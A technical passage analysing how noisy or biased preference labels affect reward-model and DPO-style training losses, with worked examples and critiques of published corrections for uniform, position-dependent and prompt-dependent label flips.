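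Chowdhury and colleagues see an advantage in the larger weights. A wrong label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO, but correct labels are more common, so the average update moves the model faster in the right direction. This argument holds only if the wrong and correct labels offset each other. They do so when the model has to treat many similar pairs alike, but a flexible model can fit each label separately.

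Several labels per pair help less than one might expect. If a share q of a pair's recorded labels favours the first response, the corrected loss has its minimum where

σ(z) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

A finite margin minimises the loss only if q lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. With ten labels on the example pair, there is about a 50% chance that eight or more favour the first response, in which case no finite margin minimises the loss.

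The theorem on robust DPO avoids this problem by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, developers would need a comparable restraint, such as early stopping or a penalty on large margins. The corrected IPO loss needs no such restraint, because its squared term outweighs its linear term at large margins. For a single label at ε = 0.2, the loss is smallest at a margin of 0.83.

### Adding the flips to the model

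Forward correction leaves the logistic form of the loss unchanged and alters the prediction that goes into it. The model still predicts the clean preference, σ(u) for the recorded winner. A second step converts this into the probability of the recorded label, which is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

F(u) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)].

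Patrini and colleagues developed the method for classifiers with many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017). They put the flip rates in a matrix. Multiplying the predictions by this matrix gives the forward correction, and multiplying the losses by its inverse gives the backward correction. With two classes, the backward correction is Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss.

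On a pair that the model can fit freely, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted frequency of recorded labels matches the actual one. This requires

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

so σ(z) = p, the clean solution. For the example pair, the expected loss is 0.573 at a margin of 2.20 and 0.594 at 1.05, so it puts the two margins in the right order.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise this loss as biased because its expected value differs from that of the clean loss. In this case the expected values are 0.573 and 0.325 respectively, but the bias does not move the minimum. Forward correction is maximum-likelihood estimation for the noisy labels, so if both the flip rate and the Bradley–Terry model are right, standard theory implies that no other regular estimator has smaller errors in large samples.

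Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this loss with a flip rate that a second model learns for each pair. They give the weight of a comparison in the gradient, which for a uniform rate is

σ(−u) × (1 − 2ε)σ(u)/[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)].

The first factor is DPO's usual weight. The second is the probability, according to the model, that this label was not set by a coin toss, because flipping 20% of labels has the same effect as replacing 40% of them with coin tosses, half of which give the correct label. This probability is 0.73 if the label agrees with a margin of 2.20 and 0.23 if the label contradicts it.

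As a result, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little influence, as with the sigmoid loss. The loss also stays between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, or 0.22 and 1.61 at ε = 0.2. The loss on a single label still falls as the margin grows, but it levels off at the lower bound and its gradient shrinks toward zero. The drawbacks are that the loss is not convex and that a model that starts out confidently wrong will correct itself slowly.

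### When forward correction misses the clean solution

Xu, Ye and colleagues state in Theorem 4.3 that the forward-corrected loss on flipped data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. This requires the correct flip rate and a model that can represent the clean preferences.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. Fitting any one of these preferences exactly requires a reward margin of 2.20, but the margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so no reward function fits all three. If the pairs are equally common, the logistic loss on clean labels is lowest when A leads B and B leads C by 1.63. When 20% of the labels are flipped and the assumed flip rate is correct, forward correction makes both margins 2.03. Unbiased correction gives 1.63, because its expected loss equals the clean loss for every model, including models that fit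 badly.

Both corrections rank the responses in the same order here. The margins differ in size because forward correction gives less weight to errors at large margins, where the predicted frequency of recorded labels barely changes. It therefore allows too large a margin of A over C to fit the other two pairs better.

Unbiased correction assumes less about the model, but forward correction works better on small datasets. The unbiased loss is most clearly the better choice when the reward model cannot represent the true preferences but has very many labels.

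### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a hard label with a mixture. At ε = 0.2, a comparison recorded as a win for the first response counts as 80% of a win and 20% of a loss:

S(u) = (1 − ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u).

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed this loss in 2023 for DPO with noisy labels and called it conservative DPO (cDPO). Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from forward correction. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so S is an upper bound on F.

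The bound is exact at a margin of zero and gets looser as the margin grows. When the label agrees with a margin of 2.20, F is 0.30 and S is 0.54. Minimising S is therefore a poor substitute for minimising F on pairs with strong preferences.

The even and odd parts show how large the effect is. Smoothing gives

S(z) = e(z) + (1 − 2ε)o(z),

so it shrinks the odd part by the same factor as the flips do. On noisy labels the shrinkage happens twice, and the odd part falls to (1 − 2ε)² = 0.36 of its clean size. In expectation, smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the labels at random, which would raise the total flip rate to 32%. The target margin for the example pair falls from 1.05 to 0.59, and the predicted preference from 74% to 64%.

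Smoothing therefore adds to the bias from flips. In the earlier example of three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, DPO with 20% flips still achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement on the RLHF objective. Adding smoothing at the same rate reduces this to just over half.

The reason to use smoothing is limited data. On a single recorded label, S reaches its minimum where σ(u) = 1 − ε, which is a margin of 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Like IPO, S therefore gives every label a finite target, so a model that memorises its training labels will make only moderate errors.

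Suppose a model is trained on one recorded label for each of many pairs like the example pair and fits every label separately. With smoothing, its margin is 1.39 in the direction of each label, and its average loss on clean labels is 0.65. Without smoothing, a model whose margins reach 5 has an average clean loss of 1.55, far worse than the 0.69 from giving both responses the same reward. The unbiased correction would make the margins even larger.

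Smoothing is also convex, easy to implement and safe if the assumed flip rate is too high, because too much smoothing only makes the policy more cautious. It makes sense as a form of regularisation when a model is likely to memorise its data. Liang and colleagues argue that it reduces the effect of noise only slightly, because the model still trains on the wrong labels.

The table gives the weight of a comparison in the gradient at ε = 0.2. A negative weight reduces the recorded winner's margin.

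| Margin u towards the recorded label | No correction | Unbiased | Forward | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.19 |

### A wrong guess of the rate

Suppose the true flip rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′. On a pair that the model can fit freely, both unbiased and forward correction then aim for

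σ(z) = (p̃ − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′), where p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

An assumed rate that is too low leaves the correction incomplete, and one that is too high exaggerates every preference. With a true rate of 0.1 and an assumed rate of 0.2, the formula becomes (0.8p − 0.1)/0.6. This is above 1 when p exceeds 0.875 and negative when p is below 0.125, so the loss has no finite optimum for pairs in either range.

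| Clean preference p | Clean target margin | True rate 0.2, assumed 0.1 | True rate 0.1, assumed 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.39 | infinite |

If the developer overestimates the flip rate in this way, no finite margin minimizes either expected loss for the 90% pair, even with unlimited data. The expected unbiased loss keeps falling by about 0.03 for each unit of margin. But the expected forward loss falls by less than 0.002 in total beyond a margin of 4, so training with the forward loss would effectively stop near there.

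Underestimating the rate is safer than overestimating it. With a true rate of 0.2, assuming 0.1 gives the 90% pair a margin of 1.39, which is still below the clean target but closer to it than the 1.05 obtained without correction. A developer unsure of the rate is therefore safer choosing a value at the low end of the plausible range when using the unbiased loss. A symmetric loss does not require a rate, but it does not preserve the strength of the preferences.

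### Finding the rate

The recorded frequency on one pair gives an upper limit on ε but cannot determine it. Under uniform noise, the long-run share of recorded comparisons that one response wins against another is at most 1 − ε, so a long-run share of 95% rules out any flip rate above 5%. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs before any labels are flipped, the largest long-run share equals 1 − ε, which gives the flip rate exactly.

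Chowdhury and colleagues assume the flip rate is known in their theory but tune it in practice. For HH-RLHF, they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because the resulting policy ranked held-out pairs most accurately. Uniform flips in the held-out labels do not invalidate this comparison, since the zero–one loss is symmetric. But the correction mainly changes the size of the margins, and ranking accuracy does not depend on that size, so the rate chosen this way could be far from the true flip rate.

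The Bradley–Terry model offers another way to estimate the flip rate ε, because its log-odds must add up across pairs. For example, three responses might have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, with 20% of labels flipped. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.1, the corrected log-odds for the two adjacent pairs add up to 2.60, but the corrected log-odds for the outer pair are 1.83. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.2, both figures are 4, which is the true reward difference. With enough labels on connected pairs, forward correction could estimate ε along with the rewards.

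This method fails if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. Even if none of these labels is wrong, forward correction with an adjustable rate can fit the data perfectly with a 10% flip rate and infinite margins. The fitted model would then count ordinary disagreement as error and imply that all annotators agree.

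### The URM and UDPO losses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose two losses for uniform flips, one for reward models (URM) and one for DPO (UDPO). They begin by asking how to convert a margin learned from noisy labels into a clean one. With a = ε/(1 − ε), the answer is

clean margin = log[(e^z̃ − a)/(1 − a·e^z̃)],

where z̃ is the noisy margin. At ε = 0.2, a is 0.25, and the formula turns the example pair's noisy margin of 1.05 into 2.20.

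A developer can't apply this conversion after training the reward model, because reinforcement learning uses the rewards of single responses and the formula applies to pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore build the conversion into the loss. Both of their losses have the form

−log[(e^u + a)/(e^u + 1)],

with the reward model's margin in URM and DPO's implicit margin in UDPO.

URM and UDPO are forward corrections, despite the word "unbiased" in their names. The fraction equals σ(u) + aσ(−u), which is the forward-corrected probability divided by 1 − ε. The loss is therefore F(u) + log(1 − ε), and the constant does not affect training. Everything above about forward correction applies to both, including the bounded loss and the fading influence of labels that contradict the model. Xu, Ye and colleagues also use the UDPO loss, with one flip rate for all pairs.

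Wang and colleagues also show that a pair has the most influence at u = ½ log a, where its weight peaks at (1 − √a)/(1 + √a). At ε = 0.2 the peak is 0.33, at a margin of 0.69 against the label. At ε = 0.4 it is only 0.10. Because these peaks are below 1, they also test versions that multiply the loss by a constant to raise the peak to 1. The constant is 3 at ε = 0.2 and about 10 at ε = 0.4. This scaling removes the need to raise the learning rate and does not move the minimum.

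### Do they need the rate?

Both losses depend on the flip rate through a. Wang and colleagues treat a as a setting to tune, and they criticise robust DPO for needing a precise estimate. Their main argument is that the loss still has the right optimum if the true flip rate is at or below the assumed one, a property they call "parameter downward compatibility". A developer could then choose a high rate.

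The proof assumes that the clean preference is unanimous (p = 1). The correct margin is then infinite, and overestimating the flip rate still gives an infinite margin. For weaker preferences, the claim is false if it refers to the size of the margin. The table above applies to URM and UDPO. When the true flip rate is 0.1 and the assumed rate is 0.2, a preference of 80% gets a margin of 2.20 instead of 1.39. The order of the two responses in each freely fitted pair is still correct.

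Robust DPO also has this property when p = 1, although Wang and colleagues say it does not. When the assumed rate is at least the true one, the formula for its optimum gives σ(z) ≥ 1, so its expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows to infinity. The difference is that robust DPO's loss has no lower limit, which could make it much more sensitive to the assumed rate in practice. Label smoothing lacks the property because its target is always finite.

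Wang and colleagues illustrate the property by training on labels for a single pair of responses, one of which is always truly better. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels and trained for 5,000 steps with 4,096 labels per step. Training with the ordinary loss gave a preference probability close to 1 − ε. With URM and UDPO, the probability approached 1 when the assumed flip rate matched the true one, and also when the assumed rate was 40% and the true rate was 20%. These results agree with the theory, but a unanimous preference is the only case where overestimating the flip rate does not harm the target.

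They also prove that the loss is classification-calibrated for any assumed rate below one half, so under uniform flips, the model that minimizes it ranks each pair as the majority of clean labels do. They also bound the error rate of a model close to the minimum, but the bound is weak. If ε = 0.2 and the noisy risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the bound guarantees only that the model's error rate on clean labels is at most 24 percentage points above the lowest possible. For the sigmoid loss, the same bound is 3.3 points.

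## Error rates that depend on which response is shown first

The corrections so far assume that all labels flip at the same rate. Asymmetric noise, which arises, for example, when a tired annotator sometimes clicks left without reading, requires two rates. Let ε₊ be the probability that a label flips when the clean label favours the first response, and ε₋ the probability that it flips when the clean label favours the second. "First" refers to the response's position on the annotator's screen.

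The same bookkeeping as for uniform flips gives

p̃ = (1 − ε₊)p + ε₋(1 − p) = ε₋ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)p.

When the two rates are equal, this is the formula for uniform noise, which moves every preference towards ½. Unequal rates move preferences towards ε₋/(ε₊ + ε₋) instead, and on the way some of them cross ½. If the two rates add up to less than 1, the recorded majority favours the first response only when

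p > (½ − ε₋)/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋).

| ε₊ | ε₋ | Preferences move towards | The first response wins the recorded majority if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The third row describes an annotator who clicks left without reading on 30% of comparisons. If people truly prefer the left-hand answer 40% of the time, 58% of the recorded labels will still favor it. Collecting more labels in the same way only makes a majority for the wrong answer more likely.

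### The argument that order makes no difference

Liang and colleagues assume uniform flips in ROPO and hold that this loses no generality. They remark, without proof, that symmetric and asymmetric noise are equivalent in preference data because swapping the two responses reverses the correct label. The abstract of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the SymPO paper, likewise says that asymmetric noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise".

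Errors that depend on which response is shown first differ from class-dependent errors in ordinary classification, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. A response shown first in one comparison can be shown second in the next. In classification, if a labeller misses more cats than dogs, rearranging the photographs doesn't remove the bias, because it doesn't change which animal each photograph shows.

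One pair of responses is enough to test this. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and a faulty left-hand button registers 40% of its clicks as clicks on the right. Then ε₊ = 0.4 and ε₋ = 0.

- If A is always on the left, it wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the recorded labels.
- If B is always on the left, B wins 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so A wins 82%.
- If the order is random, A wins the average of these, 62%.

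The last figure is what uniform flips would give at a rate of 0.2, the average of the two rates, so the equivalence holds when the order is random. When A is always on the left, the preference reverses, and the logistic loss has a target margin of −0.32 for A over B, compared with 0.49 under random order and 0.85 with clean labels.

The cases in between follow from a slightly more general formula. If A is in the first slot with probability q, then A's recorded share differs from one half by

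(1 − ε₊ − ε₋)(p − ½) + (ε₋ − ε₊)(q − ½),

where p is the probability that people truly prefer A. The first term is the effect of uniform flips at the average rate. The second is the effect of the order, and it vanishes only if the two rates are equal or q = ½. With the faulty button, A keeps its majority as long as it is on the left less than 80% of the time. A response that people prefer only 55% of the time loses its majority once it is on the left more than 57.5% of the time, so close comparisons need a well-balanced order.

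### What SymPO's lemma proves

Lemma 1 in the 2025 version of the SymPO paper is the formal version of the claim, and it allows any two flip rates below one half. Its proof, in Appendix C.1, begins with the correct observation that swapping the two responses in a record and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, because the margin and the label both change sign.

The proof then tosses a fair coin for each pair and swaps the responses if it lands heads. After this, half the clean labels favour the first response. The probability that a label is wrong is also the same for both values of the clean label, namely

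πε₊ + (1 − π)ε₋,

where π is the share of clean labels that favoured the first response before the swaps. From this the proof concludes that the risk under asymmetric noise equals the risk under symmetric noise.

I don't think that last step follows, because the coin tosses equalise only the average error rate. Under uniform noise, a true win for A and a true win for B are equally likely to flip on every pair. In the faulty-button example with A always on the left, π = 0.7, so the lemma's rate is 0.28. Uniform flips at that rate would give A 58.8% of the recorded labels, but A has 42%, both before and after the swaps. The swaps change where the file lists the two responses, but 40% of A's true wins are still recorded as losses, and none of B's are.

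According to Proposition 1 in the same paper, which rests on the lemma, asymmetric noise never changes which of two reward functions has the lower risk if the loss is symmetric. The test pair gives a counterexample, with one reward function that gives A a margin of 1 over B and another that gives it −1. On clean labels, their sigmoid risks are 0.41 and 0.59, so the function with the correct order has the lower risk. On labels recorded with A always on the left, the risks are 0.54 and 0.46, which favors the wrong order. The remaining steps of the proof use the unbiased correction of Natarajan and colleagues and the theorem of van Rooyen and colleagues, and they are sound if the noise is uniform.

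The even and odd parts of the loss show what is missing. For a symmetric loss with constant K and odd part o, the noisy risk under two rates is

R̃ = (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)R + (ε₊ + ε₋)K/2 + (ε₋ − ε₊)E[o(z)].

The last term depends on the model but not on the labels. When ε₋ is the larger rate, this term pushes the model to score the left response above the right one. If each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, every margin z is matched by an equally likely −z, so the odd part averages to zero and the relation is affine.

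The equivalence holds only if, for every pair of responses, the annotator is equally likely to see either order, and the order affects only the flips, not the clean judgement. Balancing the order across the whole dataset is not enough. Suppose a script puts the newer model's answer on the left for coding questions and on the right for an equal number of poems. That answer appears on each side half the time overall, but the bias favours one model on code and the other on poetry.

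Under this assumption, the equivalence holds for every loss, because A's recorded share on each pair is the same as under uniform flips at the average rate. The logistic loss therefore shrinks margins as it does under uniform noise. The experiments in the 2025 version of the SymPO paper flip labels at a single rate, so they don't test the lemma. The conference version of ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, reports better results than all baselines under four "practical" noise settings and under random flips. These results support the method but don't show whether the two kinds of noise are equivalent.

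### Shuffling after the labels are in

If A was always on the left, shuffling the responses before training does not repair the data. When A won, the loss for a reward model or a DPO policy is the same at every margin whether A is listed first or second, so shuffling has no effect on either. The faulty button introduced the errors when the annotator clicked, so only the order at that moment matters.

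Shuffling helps a preference model that reads both responses in sequence, because such a model can otherwise learn to favour a slot. After shuffling, the slot carries no information about the label. The model will still learn that B beats A, because B is recorded as the winner.

Many datasets label the two responses in each comparison as chosen and rejected but do not record which was shown first. Wang and colleagues use this notation in their noise model, which has a single flip rate. The notation cannot express two flip rates that depend on display order. Leaving out the order does little harm if annotators saw the responses in random order, but otherwise nobody can tell from the dataset how the order affected the labels.

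Training on win rates is less exposed to this problem. Suppose the judge always sees the policy's response first and the opponent's second. The recorded win rate is then

J̃ = ε₋ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)J,

which is affine for every policy. With ε₊ = 0.4 and ε₋ = 0, true win rates of 60% and 50% become 36% and 30%. A recorded 50% no longer means that the policy and its opponent are equally good, but the better policy still has the higher score, because every policy is judged from the same slot.

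### Errors that follow the response

The SymPO paper describes an annotator with a fixed preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. A milder version of this annotator might record a win for GPT-4 in 40% of the cases where GPT-3.5's response is truly better, and make no other errors. On a pair where GPT-4's response deserves to win 30% of the time, it would then win 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the recorded labels. This rate is the same whether GPT-4's response appears on the left or the right, so randomizing the order doesn't change the error.

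Random order also hides this error from an audit that compares error rates by slot. Half of the wrong labels come from comparisons with GPT-4 on the left and half from comparisons with it on the right. An audit of this pair would therefore find a flip rate of 28% for both true first-slot wins and true second-slot wins, which looks like uniform noise. If the developer then applies the single-rate correction from the previous section, the estimate of GPT-4's true share becomes (0.58 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.56) = 68%, which is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 58%.

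Swapping after labelling becomes useful if the dataset records which model wrote each response, because the developer can then list GPT-4's response first in every record, regardless of the order the annotator saw. The noise is then asymmetric, with ε₊ = 0 and ε₋ = 0.4, and a correction with two rates gives the correct answer, (0.58 − 0.4)/0.6 = 30%. This works only if the favouritism is equally strong for all of GPT-4's responses. If the annotator is instead reacting to something like length, the flip rate varies with the responses.

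Wang and colleagues name lack of professional knowledge, carelessness and social bias as common causes of noisy preferences. Errors from carelessness can easily depend on which response is shown first, but social bias depends on what the response says, so randomising the order doesn't remove it. Hiding which model wrote each response may not help much either if annotators recognise a model by its style. A policy trained on these labels can also learn to imitate the favoured style, which changes how often labels on its own responses are flipped as training goes on.

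### Measuring position bias and self-preference

An overall noise rate gives little information about either problem. Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite estimates of 20% to 40% for real preference data, but do not break them down by slot or by author. With the same faulty button, the overall rate on the test pair is 28% if A is always on the left, 20% if the order is random, and 12% if B is always on the left.

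Position bias is cheap to measure when the order was random and the dataset kept the slots. Clean labels would favour the first slot half the time, so the recorded share of first-slot wins is

½ + (ε₋ − ε₊)/2.

With the faulty button, that share is 30%, so the two error rates differ by 0.4. In a dataset of 100,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of the share is about 0.16 percentage points, so even a 51% share would be clear evidence of bias.

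Developers can show an AI judge the same pairs in both orders. Contradictory choices can come from a weak preference as well as from position bias, so their direction is more informative. On the test pair with the faulty button, the judge picks the response shown second in both orders in 47.6% of trials, and the response shown first in both orders in 7.6%. The 40-point difference is again the gap between the two error rates. Human annotators may remember their first answer, so it is easier to show each order to different people.

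Neither test gives the error rates. If the first slot is recorded as preferred in 42% of comparisons with A on the left and 18% with B on the left, the data fit both p = 0.7 with rates of 0.4 and 0 and p = 0.8 with rates of 0.5 and 0.1. A developer needs a sample of comparisons with trusted labels to tell these cases apart. With 400 trusted comparisons for each value of the clean label, an estimated rate of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.02.

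Showing each pair in both orders doesn't detect self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, because the judge's response wins in either slot. Measuring it requires an outside standard, such as the verdicts of trusted people on the same pairs. Suppose a judge's own responses win 58% of its verdicts but only 30% of the trusted people's. The judge has then reversed (0.58 − 0.30)/0.70 = 40% of its true losses, provided it never errs in the other direction. Calling these reversals errors assumes that the trusted people define the clean label. The judge may prefer its own responses because they fit its view of a good answer, and the percentages would be the same as under favouritism.

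A bias can also go undetected when the same model labels the training data and evaluates the trained policy. UltraFeedback Binarized takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings, and Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the policies they trained on it. Any bias GPT-4 has toward a particular style would enter the training labels and then favour the policy in the evaluation.

### A correction with two rates

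Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased correction extends to unequal rates. The loss now depends on which slot won. For a recorded first-slot win it is

L₊(z) = [(1 − ε₋)ℓ(z) − ε₊ℓ(−z)]/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋),

and for a recorded second-slot win it is

L₋(z) = [(1 − ε₊)ℓ(−z) − ε₋ℓ(z)]/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋).

If the clean label favours the first response, the recorded label agrees with probability 1 − ε₊, and the average loss (1 − ε₊)L₊ + ε₊L₋ equals ℓ(z). If the clean label favours the second response, the average loss is ℓ(−z). The expected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the clean risk for every model, whatever the order of the responses.

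With the logistic loss, the formulas reduce to

L₊(z) = ℓ(z) − ε₊z/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋) and L₋(z) = ℓ(−z) + ε₋z/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋).

For the faulty button, L₋ is the ordinary loss, and L₊ is the ordinary loss minus 0.67z. The extra term favors the first response, which compensates for the first-slot wins that the button failed to record. On the test pair with A always on the left, the corrected loss is minimized where σ(z) = (0.42 − 0)/0.6 = 0.7, the clean preference. Forward correction has the same minimum and predicts a recorded first-slot win with probability ε₋ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)σ(z).

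A single-rate correction fails on this pair. At the average rate of 0.2, its target is (0.42 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.37, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.42. Swapping the two correct rates gives an even worse target, (0.42 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.03.

The two-rate correction requires knowing both error rates and which response was shown first, and the rates must add up to less than 1. If the order is random, the unbiased correction needs only the correct sum of the rates to be right on average, because mistakes in dividing the sum between the two positions cancel across the two orders. If the random order wasn't recorded, the single-rate correction at half that sum is enough.

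It is still worth keeping a record of which slot each response appeared in. When the test pair is shown in random order, a label with a known slot carries about 28% more statistical information about p than a label without one, because a recorded win for the left-hand response is always genuine, while a recorded win for the right-hand response may be an error.

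## Flip rates that differ between prompts

Under prompt-dependent noise, each prompt x has its own flip rate ε(x), which is the same for every pair of responses to that prompt and for both values of the clean label. A model's clean risk on prompt x is R_x, and its overall clean risk R is the average of R_x over all prompts.

Within a single prompt the noise is uniform. With a symmetric loss, the noisy risk on that prompt is therefore (1 − 2ε(x))R_x + Kε(x), and averaging over prompts gives

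R̃ = E[(1 − 2ε(x))R_x] + Kε̄,

where ε̄ is the mean flip rate. Ghosh and colleagues derive the same formula for classifiers. The term Kε̄ is the same for every model, but each prompt's risk now has its own weight, 1 − 2ε(x), so noisy prompts count for less.

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[ε(x)R_x] = ε̄R + Cov(ε(x), R_x). Substituting this gives

R̃ = (1 − 2ε̄)R + Kε̄ − 2·Cov(ε(x), R_x).

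Uniform noise at the mean rate would give only the first two terms. The covariance is positive for a model that does worst on the noisiest prompts, and the formula subtracts it, so such a model looks better than it is. The relation is affine if the covariance is the same for every model. It is also affine if the models differ only on prompts that share one flip rate, because the covariance then changes linearly with R.

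The proof behind SymPO doesn't cover this case. Nishimori and colleagues leave prompts out of their notation and treat the flip rates as constants.

### Two prompts and a wrong choice

Suppose a dataset has two equally common prompts, one asking for a birthday verse and one asking about a drug dose. Labels flip 5% of the time on verses and 40% of the time on doses. With the zero–one loss, K = 1 and the risk is the share of labels that differ from a model's predictions.

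| Prompt | Flip rate | Model 1, clean | Model 2, clean | Model 1, noisy | Model 2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Dose | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.415 |

Model 2 is better on clean labels, but model 1, which does no better than chance on drug doses, has the lower noisy risk. The covariance is 0.035 for model 1 and −0.026 for model 2, so subtracting twice it lowers model 1's noisy risk by 0.07 and raises model 2's by about 0.05.

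Model 2 is ahead by 0.40 on doses and behind by 0.30 on verses. The noisy labels multiply its lead by 0.2 and its deficit by 0.9. The lead shrinks to 0.08 and the deficit to 0.27, so Model 2 falls behind overall. With the flip rate on verses fixed at 5%, the ranking reverses once the flip rate on doses exceeds about 16%.

More data from the same annotators would only make the wrong choice more certain. A held-out test set labeled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem either, because model 1's predictions would differ from 32% of the labels and model 2's from 41.5%.

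### When the best model stays best

The model that is best on clean labels stays best on noisy labels if every flip rate is below one half and that model has the lowest clean risk on every prompt. All the weights are then positive, so a model that minimises every term of the average also minimises the average, whatever the size of the weights. In the example, neither model is best on both prompts. A third model with a clean risk of 0.10 on each prompt would have the lowest average risk on both clean and noisy labels, and its noisy risk would be 0.28.

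*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that for symmetric losses the clean and noisy minimisers coincide when the model can be any function. Reward models come closer to this condition across prompts than within one. For responses to the same prompt, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Responses to different prompts are never compared, so only the model's shared parameters can force it to trade off its fit on one prompt against its fit on another.

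When prompts share parameters, flip rates that differ between them can change the sign of a model's score on some examples. Menon and colleagues analyse a linear model trained with the unhinged loss, where the solution is an average of the training examples' features, each multiplied by the strength of its clean label. Noise multiplies each example's term by a further 1 − 2ε(x), where ε(x) is its flip rate. If an example's score depends almost entirely on that example, its sign stays correct, but if the score depends heavily on other examples, those with less noise can outweigh the noisier ones and make the sign wrong. A large language model has plenty of capacity, but it is usually trained on each comparison only a few times and has to generalise from one prompt to the next, so some trade-off between prompts seems likely.

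Ghosh and colleagues use the stronger condition that the best model has a clean risk of zero. A loss that is never negative and averages zero must be zero everywhere, so this model is best on every prompt. The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, but they show that a sufficiently steep version tolerates the noise if some model makes no errors on clean labels. Human preferences rarely meet that condition. If annotators choose the first response in a pair 70% of the time, every model contradicts at least 30% of the clean labels on that pair.

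They prove that if the best clean risk is above zero, training on noisy labels gives a model whose clean risk is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times the best, where ε_max is the highest flip rate on any prompt. When ε_max is 0.40, the factor is 5. In the example, the best clean risk is 0.25, so the bound is 1.25, even though risk cannot exceed 1. The actual risk rises to 0.30. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the bound to more than two classes. If annotators pick the best of four responses and a wrong pick is equally likely to be any of the other three, the factor when ε_max is 0.40 falls to about 2.1.

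Menon and colleagues showed that any method that classifies correctly in the limit on the noisy distribution also does so on the clean one. This includes methods that use the logistic loss. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) later described symmetric losses as the only known losses that tolerate this kind of noise without an estimate of the rates, which seems too narrow for models that can represent any function. Symmetric losses do make the relation between the noisy and clean risks explicit, so a developer can correct it with weights.

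### Prompts with a rate above one half

If a prompt's flip rate exceeds one half, its weight is negative, and training rewards the model for getting that prompt wrong. Suppose the form for one type of question asks annotators to pick the worse response instead of the better one, and they miss the change 70% of the time. The flip rate is then 0.7, and the weight is 1 − 2(0.7) = −0.4. A model with a clean risk of 0.10 on these questions has a noisy risk of 0.66, while one with a clean risk of 0.90 has a noisy risk of 0.34.

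The dataset's mean flip rate can be low even when some prompts have high flip rates, so an overall audit may not reveal them. If a prompt's flip rate is exactly one half, its labels carry no information and its weight is zero.

A developer who knows that the flip rate is above one half can reverse the labels. The forward-corrected loss of Xu, Ye and colleagues does this automatically in effect, because its gradient vanishes when the estimated flip rate is one half and changes direction when the estimate is higher. An estimate on the wrong side of one half therefore pushes training in the wrong direction. If the true rate is 0.45 and the estimate is 0.55, for example, the model is trained against labels that are mostly right.

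### Unequal margins under the logistic loss

When the flip rate depends on the prompt, the logistic loss shrinks margins by different amounts on different prompts. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that DPO's target margin is still the log-odds of the recorded preference when the flip rate varies between examples. With the rates from the example, the targets are:

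| Clean preference p | Clean target margin | Verse, ε = 0.05 | Dose, ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.77 | 0.40 |

When flip rates differ between prompts, the effects within each prompt are the same as those of uniform noise, but the learned margins no longer reliably show which prompts have stronger preferences. For example, if labels are flipped much more often on prompts about doses than on prompts about verses, a 90% preference about doses can get a smaller margin than a 60% preference about verses.

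### A later stage that adds up rewards

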